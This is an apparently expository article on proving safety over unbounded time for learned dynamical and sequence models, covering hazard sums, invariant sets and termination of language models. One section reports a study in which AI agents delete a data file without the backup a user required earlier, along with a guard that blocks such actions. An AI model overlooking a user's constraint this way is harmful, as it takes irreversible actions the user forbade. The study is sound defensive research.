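# Safety guarantees over unbounded time horizons for learned sequence and dynamical models

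## What does it mean for a learned model to stay safe for ever?

A safety guarantee over an unbounded time horizon is a proof that a system will never enter a forbidden condition, or will do so with at most a stated probability, however long it runs. Control engineers seek such proofs for machines with no planned stopping time, such as power grids, and computer scientists seek them for programs with no natural end, such as operating systems. Neural networks increasingly control these systems or make predictions within them, and they learn their behaviour from data rather than following equations that someone wrote down. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, note that a limited-time guarantee often suffices for a mission with an end, but many applications need one that holds for as long as the system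 operates. An unbounded guarantee is considerably harder to prove.

### States, trajectories and violations

The *state* of a system is a description of it at one moment, full enough that the past adds nothing to a forecast of the next step. For a car it might hold position, heading and speed. Time moves in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of learning-based control, write one step essentially as

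x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

Here x is the state, u is the input a controller chooses, and w is the *disturbance*, an input the controller does not choose. Examples of disturbances are wind, sensor noise, an adversary's move and the error in an engineer's model of the car.

The sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … is a *trajectory*. The *safe set* contains the states the designer permits, such as all positions inside the lane, and a *violation* is a trajectory's first departure from that set. The *horizon* of a guarantee is the number of steps it covers; an unbounded or infinite horizon covers every future step. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which applies control theory to AI agents, uses "safe set" more narrowly, for the states from which some course of action can still prevent a violation. A car at full speed one metre from a wall is inside the safe set as defined above, since it has hit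 nothing yet, but outside the narrower one.

### Where the learning comes in

A learned dynamical model uses a network in one of two roles. The network may stand in for f, predicting the next state from the current state and input. Brunke and colleagues split f into a part that physics supplies and a remainder that has to come from data. Or the network may be the controller, as in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021). That paper studies a closed loop in which the network maps the state to an action, the dynamics produce the next state, and that state goes back into the network. It also points out that checking a network in isolation gives guarantees only about its inputs and outputs. Whether a car stays in its lane, for example, depends on the whole loop.

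*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) defines an autoregressive sequence model as a probability distribution over the next symbol given all the symbols before it. To write text, a language model draws a token (a word or piece of a word) from this distribution, appends it to the history and draws again. This process fits the equation above if the state is the entire history and w is the randomness of the draw. The state then grows at every step, which is awkward for methods that expect a fixed-length list of numbers.

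When a language model acts as an agent, some of its outputs are tool calls that affect the world. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, treat the language model as the controller and the surrounding software as the system it controls. They replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write to files or whether an irreversible call has already executed. This is sound only if those facts, together with the next action, determine the probabilities of what the software does next. Their unsafe states are absorbing, meaning the system cannot leave them, because nobody can take back a deleted database or a wired payment. They bound the risk over a task of T steps, not for ever. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and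 Safety Persistence* (2026) also uses a finite horizon, and defines a conversation as safe if each of its k turns is safe.

### Every violation has a date

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally defined safety requirements for programs. Informally, a safety requirement is that some bad thing must not happen. Formally, if an infinite run breaks the requirement, then there is a step i such that every infinite continuation of the run's first i states also breaks it. They contrast this with a liveness requirement, which is that something good must eventually happen, for example that a program finishes. No finite run can break a liveness requirement, because however long a program has been running, it may still finish.

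A finite stretch of a run can therefore definitely refute a safety property, but it can definitely confirm only the opposite kind of property, such as "the system leaves the safe set at some point". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates this point. Suppose a controller takes a hundred steps a second, stores the step count in a 32-bit counter and fails when the counter overflows. It will run flawlessly for 497 days and fail on day 498.

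Probabilities behave in the same way. Write p(T) for the probability that the trajectory stays in the safe set through step T, and p(∞) for the probability that it stays there for ever. Since every violation has a date, the probability of ever having one is a sum over dates:

1 − p(∞) = P(violation at step 0) + P(violation at step 1) + P(violation at step 2) + …

The terms up to step T add up to 1 − p(T), so p(T) never increases as T grows, and its limit is p(∞). This follows from continuity of measure, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses to study whether a text generator ever stops. For sequence models, Du and colleagues build a probability measure over infinite sequences from the probabilities of finite beginnings. A model's next-token probabilities therefore determine p(∞), even if nobody can compute it.

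For systems whose next state depends only on the present one, Tkachev and Abate (2012) describe the same decrease of p(T) towards p(∞) in *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes*. They warn that the decrease may not be equally fast from every starting state, so there may be no single T at which p(T) is close to p(∞) for all of them. Because p(T) bounds p(∞) only from above, a test over T steps can refute a claim about all time but cannot by itself establish one.

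Tkachev and Abate also show how wrong an approximate model can be about long-run safety. Take a process that, from some starting state, stays safe for ever with probability 1. Now alter it so that at each step it jumps to an unsafe state with probability δ. In the measure they use, the one-step predictions of the two processes differ by at most 2δ. But for any δ above 0, however small, the altered process eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1. With δ at one in a million, it stays safe for a thousand steps with probability 0.999, which few test campaigns would distinguish from 1. A network can therefore learn the true dynamics to very high one-step accuracy and still be wrong about the probability of staying safe for ever by the largest possible margin.

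### Four claims that go by the name of safety

People use "safe for ever" for at least four claims, and the differences between them matter a good deal once the horizon is infinite.

The strongest is that every trajectory is safe. Lechner and colleagues call this sure safety: no run that starts in the permitted region, with any action the controller could possibly select, reaches an unsafe state at any time. A text generator has sure safety with respect to one banned token if its sampling code strikes that token from the list of candidates before each draw. No output of any length contains the token, whatever probabilities the network assigns. (It may of course spell out the same word with other tokens.)

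Safety with probability one is slightly weaker, because an event of probability zero can still be possible. Du and colleagues illustrate this with an infinite coin toss, where each particular sequence of heads and tails has probability zero but one of them must occur. A violation at a definite step can also be possible and have probability zero. Suppose that w is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at each step and that the only unsafe event is w = 0.5 exactly. The probability of hitting that value is zero at each step, and the sum of these probabilities over infinitely many steps is still zero. The system is therefore safe for ever with probability one, although a trajectory that hits 0.5 exists.

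In practice, a model that is safe with probability one is often safe on every possible run. If a model draws from a finite list of tokens, every finite string it can produce has positive probability. Any violation occurs within a finite string, so a model that is safe with probability one can never produce one. Wu and colleagues prove a related result for continuous states. They assume that the dynamics are continuous, that the safe set includes its boundary, and that disturbances land arbitrarily near any point of the permitted range with positive probability. If one sequence of disturbances takes the system out of the safe set at step k, then so do all sequences close enough to it over those k steps. Together those sequences have positive probability, so the system is not safe with probability one.

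A still weaker claim is that the system stays safe for ever with probability at least 1 − ε. Here ε bounds the probability of any violation over the entire infinite run. For example, a delivery robot might first have to cross an icy bridge, where it falls with probability 0.01, and then work on a fenced floor it cannot leave. Then p(T) is 0.99 for every T after the crossing, and so is p(∞). Lechner and colleagues object that such a claim can be too weak for critical systems, because a 99.9% guarantee for each vehicle is not good enough if millions of them are on the road. For a million vehicles, that guarantee would allow up to a thousand expected violations.

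It also matters whether the probability applies to the whole trajectory or to each time step separately. The condition in Wu and colleagues is that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the state is safe at all times. The probabilistic constraint in Brunke and colleagues is that, at each time up to N, the constraint holds with probability at least p. Suppose that in a fleet of a hundred robots, a different one leaves the safe set at each step and then returns. At every step a randomly chosen robot is inside the safe set with probability 0.99, but after a hundred steps every robot has left it once.

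The last claim is that, over a long run, the system spends only a small fraction of its steps outside the safe set. This permits infinitely many departures. For example, a system could leave the safe set at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, returning each time. In the first million steps it leaves 20 times, a fraction of 0.00002. As the run continues, the number of departures grows without limit, but the number of steps grows faster, so the fraction tends to zero. A system that leaves at a fixed rate of one step in a thousand does worse, with about a thousand departures in each million steps, yet both systems can have p(∞) = 0.

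A guarantee about the average over time may be exactly what the owner of an occasionally overheated room cares about, but it is close to worthless when the failure is a deleted database. Forecasting methods that guarantee 90% coverage in the long run offer only this kind of average. The same is roughly true of reinforcement-learning methods that keep an expected total cost below a threshold, which Lechner and colleagues observe make violations unlikely but still possible. Brunke and colleagues mention a common variant that discounts the cost at step k by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 1,000 carries about 0.00004 of the weight of one at the start, so a system can stay well below the threshold and still go wrong late in its operation.

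Sure safety implies the other three. Safety with probability 1 − ε does not imply the average claim, because the robot that fell off the bridge stays outside the safe set forever.

### Two kinds of tail assumption

A proof about all time must cover cases that nobody has checked, including time steps later than any test has reached and disturbances larger than any on record. A *tail assumption* is anything the proof assumes about these steps or disturbances.

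For late steps the useful quantity is the *hazard*, the probability of a first violation at the next step given everything that has happened so far. Two tiny recurrent networks (networks that carry a hidden state from one step to the next) from Du and colleagues show how much can turn on it. Each network can emit only the letter "a" or an end marker; count the end marker as the violation. In one network the hazard is 1/(eᵗ + 1), counting from t = 0, so it runs 0.5, 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and falls away exponentially. That network ends at some point with probability of about 0.702 and goes on for ever with the remaining 0.298. In the other the hazard is 1/(t + 1), counting from t = 1, so it runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5. The chance of still running after T steps is

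1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

which tends to zero. Both hazards are positive at every step, both start at one half and both shrink towards zero, but only one of the networks has any chance of lasting. An engineer who knows merely that the hazard is shrinking does not know which case applies.

Assumptions about extreme disturbances concern the *support* of w, the set of values it can take. A uniform distribution has bounded support, while a Gaussian has unbounded support, so a Gaussian disturbance can be arbitrarily large. Brunke and colleagues describe robust control as giving guarantees for disturbances within a bound that the engineer specifies beforehand. Wu and colleagues let the distribution of w be unknown but still assume a known, bounded set that contains every disturbance. A thousand recorded gusts of wind cannot establish such a bound, because the next gust may be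 stronger than all of them. The bound has to come from another source, perhaps physics or the maximum force of an actuator. Unbounded support can also come from the controller itself. Lechner and colleagues note that networks with random Gaussian weights typically have some small chance of producing an unsafe action.

One small system is enough to raise both issues:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t), with safe set |x| ≤ 1.

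Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, scaled so that the edges lie at −1 and 1. A learned steering controller removes a tenth of the deviation at each step, and w is the combined effect of gusts, bumps and the learned model's errors. Without disturbances, a car that starts at the edge moves to 0.9, then 0.81, comes within 0.1 of the centre after 22 steps and never leaves the lane. With disturbances, the formula alone does not determine whether the car stays in its lane for ever. That depends on whether w has a largest possible size and how that size compares with the pull back to the centre. If there is no largest size, it depends on how rare the big pushes are and whether they become rarer over time. Data may not show which case holds. A Gaussian and a Gaussian cut off at five standard deviations will usually fit a thousand readings of w equally well, but a push of size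 2, which would throw the car out of the lane from any position in it, is possible under the first and may be impossible under the second.

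## When does a small chance of failure at each step become certain failure?

A run is safe through step T only if it is safe at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. Suppose the system starts inside the safe set, and let h(t) be its hazard at step t. Of the runs that are still safe after step t − 1, a fraction h(t) violate at step t and the remaining fraction, 1 − h(t), go on. Therefore

p(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

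This formula does not assume the steps are independent. If a near miss at step 5 makes step 6 more dangerous, h(6) already includes the extra danger. The same product applies to a conversation that counts as safe only if every turn is safe. Even when every factor is very close to 1, the infinite product is zero exactly when the hazards sum to infinity.

### Why the sum decides

For any x between 0 and 1, 1 − x is at most e⁻ˣ. Putting this bound in place of every factor gives

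p(T) ≤ exp(−[h(1) + h(2) + … + h(T)]).

If the hazards add up to infinity, the right-hand side falls to zero as T grows, so p(∞) = 0 and a violation is certain, meaning it has probability one.

If the hazards have a finite sum and none of them equals 1, some runs stay safe forever. Because the sum is finite, the hazards after some step N add up to less than one half, so fewer than half of the runs that are safe at step N ever fail. Some runs reach step N safely, because the probability of doing so is the product of N positive survival probabilities, one for each step. Du and colleagues state that, for hazards below 1, the infinite product of the survival probabilities is zero exactly when the sum of the hazards is infinite.

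The h(t) in the product is an average over all safe histories and is usually unknown. It can be easier to argue for a floor, a number ε(t) such that the hazard at step t is at least ε(t) after every safe history. Then h(t) is also at least ε(t), so a violation is certain if the floors have an infinite sum. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for AI agents as its "almost-sure entry" proposition. The proof is the calculation above with floors in place of hazards, and it does not require independence between model outputs, tasks or changes in the environment.

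The closest classical results are the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas, which concern any sequence of events. If the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many happen. The second lemma needs independence because it uses unconditional probabilities. Suppose 1% of robots leave the factory with a dead brake and violate at every step, while the rest never violate. The probability of a violation is 0.01 at every step, so the sum is infinite, yet 99% of the robots stay safe forever. The hazard, which is conditional on no earlier violation, is 0.01 at step 1 and zero afterwards, because any robot that survives its first step has a working brake.

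The sum of the hazards differs from the sum over dates in the previous section, whose total S is the chance of ever failing. The term for step t in that earlier sum is q(t) = p(t − 1) × h(t), the probability, judged before the run starts, that the first violation comes at step t. S can never exceed 1, so a finite S does not rule out certain failure. For the recurrent network with hazard 1/(t + 1), q(t) is 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. These add up to exactly 1, so the network is certain to fail eventually. The test is therefore whether the total is less than 1 when failures are counted per run started, and whether it is finite when they are counted per run still going.

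### Three small hazards

The table gives the fraction of runs that are still safe under three hazards, all of which look negligible at most steps.

| Hazard at step t | Safe for 1,000 steps | Safe for a million | Safe for a billion | Safe for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 36.8% | about 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | 0 |
| 0.01/t | 92.8% | 86.6% | 80.8% | 0 |
| 0.01/t² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

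With a constant hazard of one in a million per step, the fraction of runs that survive a million steps is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 1/e. About half of all runs fail within the first 693,000 steps, and half of the survivors fail in the next 693,000.

If the hazard at step t is 0.01/t², the hazards over all steps add up to 0.01 × π²/6, or about 0.0164. The chance of ever failing cannot exceed that sum, so more than 98% of runs never fail. Most of the risk is in the first few steps.

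The hazard 0.01/t also shrinks towards zero, but its sum grows like 0.01 times the logarithm of t, which has no limit, so every run eventually fails with probability one. About half of the runs would still be safe after 7 × 10²⁹ steps, which would take a machine running a billion steps a second more than a thousand times the present age of the universe. The average time to failure is infinite. For any likely engineering purpose, this system is much better than the one with a constant hazard of 10⁻⁶, though both are certain to fail. After a thousand steps, however, the system with the constant hazard is the least likely of the three to have failed.

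### Agents that overlook an earlier instruction

Shen and colleagues apply their proposition to agents that break a safety instruction given much earlier in a conversation. In one of their scenarios, where nobody attacks the agent or tries to mislead it, a user asks the agent to back up a file of experimental data and then delete it. After 84 messages of harmless talk about topics such as the Japanese writing system and Bauhaus architecture, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file, without mentioning the backup. The agent violates the safety instruction if it deletes the file without backing it up.

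The relevant unit of time is the "safety-critical opportunity", a moment at which the agent could break the constraint, rather than the turn of conversation. Suppose the hazard, meaning the probability of a violation at an opportunity given the safe history before it, is always at least some fixed ε > 0. Then the probability of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. Failure is not certain if the hazard stays positive but shrinks fast enough. For example, if the hazard at opportunity k is 2⁻ᵏ (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), the hazards add up to 1 and about 29% of runs stay safe forever. An agent may also reach a state from which no violation is possible, after which the hazard is zero.

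Their experiment covers 103 scenarios in six areas, including email, finance and file handling. Each scenario has four versions, in which the history is short or long and the final request does or does not repeat the constraint. They ran each model five times on each of the 412 resulting instances. They count a GHOST (their acronym for a governance hazard from overlooked safety constraints) only when, after the long history, the agent finishes the task safely if the request repeats the constraint and unsafely if it does not. This happened in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's 515 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). Rates for the other six models ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. GPT-5.5 finished unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the history was long and the request did not repeat the constraint, against 1.0% in each of the other three versions.

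The proposition needs a hazard of at least ε after *every* safe history, and the experiment does not establish this. Of the measured rates, the 12.4% is the better candidate for ε, because a hazard is defined for a single run and a GHOST event depends on a pair. If the hazard were 0.124 at every opportunity, the chance of at least one violation within 20 opportunities would be 93%, and eventual violation would be certain. But each run tests one sensitive task after one history of about 6,000 tokens, so the experiment does not measure the hazard at later opportunities in the same run. The 12.4% is also an average over scenarios. If an agent always failed on 12.4% of the kinds of task and never on the rest, the average would be the same, but a user who only ever gave it one kind of task, picked at random, would have an 87.6% chance of never seeing a violation. Shen and colleagues present the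 proposition as a sufficient condition and do not claim that every agent must eventually fail.

They also built a guard with two layers. In the first, a language model extracts and stores any lasting constraint from each user message, and the guard reminds the agent of it when a later task calls for it. In the second, a deterministic program checks each action the agent proposes and can block it or first carry out a missing step, such as the backup. With both layers, unsafe completions by GPT-5.5 fell from 12.4% to zero and GHOST events from 11.5% to zero, while safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. On Qwen3.5-4B, the GHOST rate fell from 27.8% to 1.9% with both layers, 1.7% with the program alone and 3.7% with the reminders alone. Either layer alone therefore seems to provide most of the protection, though using both produced the highest rate of safe completions.

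The guard guarantees that an action executes only if it satisfies every active rule. This assumes that the language model has noticed the constraint, written it down correctly and recognised when it applies, and it can make errors at each stage. The 515 runs without a violation also do not show that the hazard is zero. If the runs were independent and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation, all 515 would be clean about 60% of the time. Yet if the hazard stayed at one in a thousand, a violation would be certain to occur eventually.

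### A language model that never stops

In one setting, a language model's chance of failure at each step has a floor by construction. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Since e to any power is positive, no token has a probability of zero.

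If a language model's state includes the whole history, it grows at every step. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, avoid this by defining the state as the text in the model's context window, which holds at most K tokens. Each new token is added to the end, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. There are finitely many possible windows, and the probabilities of the next window depend only on the present one, so the model is a finite Markov chain. They prove that this chain can go from any window to any full window in exactly K steps.

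If a model has fixed weights, samples from its full next-token distribution and keeps generating, it will eventually produce any given finite string, including any harmful command, with probability one. There are finitely many possible windows and finitely many tokens, so the next-token probabilities have a smallest value, m, which is above zero. Whatever is in the window, the model's next n tokens therefore match a given n-token string with probability at least mⁿ. If an endless run is divided into blocks of n tokens, the hazard per block is at least this constant, which makes the string certain to appear sooner or later. A user or tool that writes into the window between blocks cannot prevent this, because the bound holds for every window.

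Whether this matters depends on the waiting time, but the theorem applies equally to short and long waits. Suppose a harmful command is ten tokens long, and the model gives each token a probability of one in a thousand once the preceding ones are in place. An attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻³⁰, so the command takes roughly 10³⁰ tokens to appear. A million copies of the model, each producing 100 tokens a second, would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ years. Now suppose the command has three tokens, where the first has a probability of one in ten thousand and each of the others follows with probability one half. The wait is then about 40,000 tokens, or under seven minutes for a single copy.

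Zekri and colleagues found the same spread in a toy network small enough to examine completely. It has two tokens and a window of three, which makes 14 states. They measured how long the chain takes to settle into its long-run frequencies at different temperatures. Temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so a low value favours the likeliest tokens more. At temperature 1 the chain took about 300 steps, and at temperature 2 about 30. At 0.2 it had not settled after a million steps, although every token still had positive probability. Nobody can examine a large model this completely. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, so m is positive but unknown.

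### Does generation end with probability one?

Most models can stop, because their vocabulary includes an end marker. The rule about sums still applies if we again treat the end marker as the violation. Du and colleagues prove that generation ends with probability one if and only if the hazard of the end marker equals 1 at some step or has an infinite sum. The hazard is the average probability of the end marker over all unfinished texts of a given length, weighted by how likely each text is. Since there are too many texts to average over, Du and colleagues mostly use a lower bound that depends only on length. If every unfinished text of length t − 1 has an end probability of at least f(t), and the f(t) add up to infinity, then generation ends with probability one. The lower bound can be zero at some steps. For example, a model that ends with probability 0.1 at each even step and never at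 odd steps still ends with probability one.

*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) had earlier covered the case where the end marker's probability has a constant lower bound. If the network's hidden state is bounded, its scores are too, so the end marker's probability stays above some positive constant ξ. The chance of reaching length t is then at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which tends to zero. Du and colleagues extend this to hidden states that grow slowly. Roughly, a recurrent network still ends if its hidden state grows no faster than log t, because the end probability then shrinks no faster than a multiple of 1/t. Of the two small networks in the previous section, the one that always ends has a hidden state of log t, and the other has a hidden state of t.

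Du and colleagues also prove that text generation by a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, ends with probability one if the number of layers is fixed. The layers map bounded inputs to bounded outputs, and the bound does not depend on the length of the text, so the end marker has at least some fixed positive probability at every step. The same is true of every other token, so a Transformer that kept generating past its end marker would eventually emit any given string, even with an unlimited context window.

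When the model can stop, a text fails only if the forbidden string appears before the end marker. If at each step the text ends with probability one in a thousand and turns harmful with probability one in a billion, it turns harmful before it ends about once in a million texts. This bounds the risk for one text of any length, but it gives little assurance for a service that starts new texts indefinitely, because the sum of the risks over all its texts is infinite.

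### Probabilities of exactly zero

Software often changes the model's probabilities before drawing a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of likely tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. All three set the probability of some tokens to exactly zero, so there is no longer a positive lower bound on every token's probability.

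Welleck and colleagues construct a recurrent network that ends its text with probability one under ordinary sampling but always ranks the end marker last. Discarding even the lowest-ranked token at each step therefore removes the end marker, and the text never ends. They also tested for non-termination in trained networks by having them continue sentences from Wikipedia. With greedy decoding, about 12% of continuations from a simple recurrent network had not ended after 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. With ordinary sampling, all had ended. For GPT-2, a small early Transformer, 38% of greedy continuations reached a limit of 500 tokens. Reaching a limit does not prove that a text is infinite, but a greedy decoder with a finite window can produce an infinite text, because once a window recurs the decoder must repeat the same loop for ever.

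One remedy adds the end marker to the list of candidate tokens at every step, which restores the minimum chance of stopping. Another redesigns the network so that the end marker's probability rises steadily until it is the most likely token. On GPT-2, the redesign cut the share of overlong texts from 38% to zero, but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 20.9 to 27.3.

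Giving an unsafe output zero probability can improve safety, provided the probability is zero at every step. Top-k sampling does not ensure this, because a token that ranks 5,000th in an ordinary context may rank third in a strange one. A deterministic filter can ensure it for a single token, as in the previous section, or for a whole string, by blocking any token that would complete the string. The filter does not change the hazard from unsafe outputs it does not recognise.

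Once some probabilities are zero, whether failure is certain depends on which states the system can still reach. Du and colleagues give a two-token example. After the token "a", their model writes another "a" with probability 0.7, ends with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes "b", after which it can only write "b" forever. The probability that it ever ends is therefore 0.1/(1 − 0.7), or one third. They show that any finite chain is certain to end exactly when every state it can reach has some path to an end. Applied to violations, this result means that a finite-state system is certain to fail unless it can reach a region with no path to a violation, like the state after "b". To do more than delay failure, a designer has to create such a region, for example with a filter that sets some probabilities to zero.

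### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

The best-known application of this arithmetic to language models concerns correctness rather than safety. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) wrote "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" in slides for a lecture at Harvard. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* gives the formula from a later talk. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

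The formula assumes that errors are independent, as LeCun acknowledges in his slides. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he has called this a strong assumption. The argument needs only a weaker one, that the chance of an error at each step is at least e whenever all earlier steps are correct. The chance of a fully correct answer after n steps is then at most (1 − e)ⁿ, even if the errors depend on one another. Showing that errors are not independent is therefore not enough to refute the conclusion.

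Errors do depend on one another. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, to isolate errors in execution. The models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models had the same problem, though letting a model reason before it answered reduced it. This dependence makes recovery harder but does not affect the chance of a flawless run, which has no earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also find reason for optimism in the same exponential arithmetic. With a constant error rate, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

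The assumption of a constant e is weaker. Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens, the decisive ones, really depend on distant context, and that the others become easier to predict as the text grows. The exponent should then be k, the number of decisive tokens, rather than n. If k grows like the logarithm of n and each decisive token goes wrong with probability 0.01, the chance of a correct text falls almost exactly as in the 0.01/t case above, to about 81% at a billion tokens and zero in the limit. The chance levels off above zero only if k stops growing, which Arbuzov and Dong think happens on some tasks.

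*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates a task's difficulty by how long a human needs to complete it, and finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that the results fit a constant hazard (chance of failure) per minute of human time. A constant hazard implies that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50%. The measured ratio was between a quarter and a sixth, which suggests that the hazard starts higher and then falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's revised view that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

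The curves behind this view have the form exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ is between 0 and 1. Their hazard falls as t grows, but t^κ has no upper limit, so the probability of success still tends to zero, only more slowly.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* also questions whether such curves show a falling hazard. Suppose that half of all tasks have a hazard of 0.1 per step and half have a hazard of 0.001. The average hazard among attempts still running starts at about 0.05 and falls to about 0.001 after 60 steps, because most attempts at the harder tasks have failed by then, even though the hazard within each attempt stays constant. Curves that compare tasks of different lengths cannot distinguish this effect from a hazard that falls as an agent works on a task, so the paper's remedy is to run agents on the same task many times.

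The most doubtful assumption for ordinary answers is that errors cannot be corrected. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the right one. This is reasonable if the output must match a reference text token by token, but it poorly describes a model that reasons before it answers. A comment in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that such a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but treats it as an empirical question whether an error model that allows recovery fits real systems better, particularly when a checker guides them.

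A model can correct a wrong sum later but can't take back a wired payment, so correction protects safety only if it comes before the action takes effect. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that corrected mistakes in time by voting on each step. It solved a 20-disk puzzle that takes over a million steps without making an error. MAKER sampled several answers for each step and, in one version, accepted the first answer to receive three votes. The result shows that such a task is possible, but not that the chance of failure at each step is zero or shrinking. If that chance were a constant one in a million, a run of this length would still be flawless about 35% of the time.

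Voting could in principle make the error probabilities summable, as some learning algorithms do. Suppose that every step offers two candidate answers, that each vote is right with probability 0.9 independently of the others, and that the system waits until one answer leads by k votes. It then chooses wrongly with probability 1/(1 + 9ᵏ). If the required lead is log₃ t + 3, rounded up, the error probability at step t is below 1/(729t²), and more than 99.7% of runs never make a mistake. The required lead grows slowly, from 16 votes at step one million to 29 at step one trillion. The weak point is the assumption that votes are independent. In the million-step experiment, a few steps needed notably more votes than the rest, which the paper treats as a sign of correlated errors. If a model is wrong more often than right on some kind of step, extra votes make the wrong choice more likely, and if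 such steps keep occurring at any constant rate, failure is certain again.

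## How does control theory prove that a system stays safe for ever?

A finite-state system is certain to fail eventually unless it can reach a region with no path to a violation. Control theorists look for such regions in systems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds. Inside such a region, the chance of a violation is zero at every step, so risk does not accumulate over time.

### One step in place of infinitely many

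Control theorists call a set of states S *invariant* if, from every state in S, the next state is also in S. They call it *robust invariant* if this holds for every disturbance the system can receive. A trajectory that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. The proof is by induction, since x(0) is in S, and if x(t) is in S, then so is x(t+1). If S lies inside the safe set, the trajectory therefore stays safe for ever.

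The induction replaces a claim about infinitely many steps with a claim about one step, which must hold at every state in S. *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (2020) compares this to an inductive invariant in computer science, a condition on a program's variables that is true at the start and that every step preserves. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999), a survey of invariant sets and their uses, already cited 178 works.

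The safe set is often not invariant. The car at full speed one metre from a wall is in the safe set, but no input can keep it there. The designer therefore has to find a smaller set in which every state has an available input that keeps the next state in the set, whatever the disturbance. *Set Invariance and Constrained Control* states that a controller can guarantee its constraints for all time, under bounded disturbances, if and only if the state is in such a set. The "only if" part holds because the states from which some strategy keeps the system safe for ever themselves form such a set. One step of that strategy must lead to another state in the set, since the rest of the strategy still works from there.

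The lane-keeping car from the first section has x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t) and the safe set |x| ≤ 1. If |w| is never above 0.1, then from any position in the lane

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.9 |x(t)| + |w(t)| ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

The whole lane is robust invariant, so the car stays in it for ever, even if an adversary chooses every gust.

Raising the bound by a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.11, breaks the proof, because a car at x = 1 can then move to 1.01. Choosing a smaller set doesn't help, because the interval from −r to r is robust invariant for disturbances up to b exactly when r is at least 10b. A steady push of 0.11 moves the car towards 1.1, where the push balances the pull back to the centre. The car leaves the lane in 23 steps if it starts at the centre, and in at most 29 steps if it starts anywhere else in the lane. If the pushes are random, independent and uniform between −0.11 and 0.11, then from every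 position there is at least some fixed positive probability of a run of pushes close enough to 0.11 to take the car out of the lane. The car therefore leaves the lane eventually with probability one, though perhaps after a very long time.

### Barrier functions

A set can be described by a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. (This h is unrelated to the hazard h(t) in the previous section.) *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to Nagumo, who worked on continuous-time systems in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, his theorem guarantees that the set is invariant if and only if h is not decreasing at any point on the boundary, where h = 0. Only the boundary matters because a continuous trajectory must cross it to leave the set.

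One condition is that the slope of h must not be zero on the boundary. For example, the set x ≥ 0 can be described by h = x³. If x falls at a constant speed, the rate of change of h is zero at x = 0, so h is not decreasing there, yet x still leaves the set.

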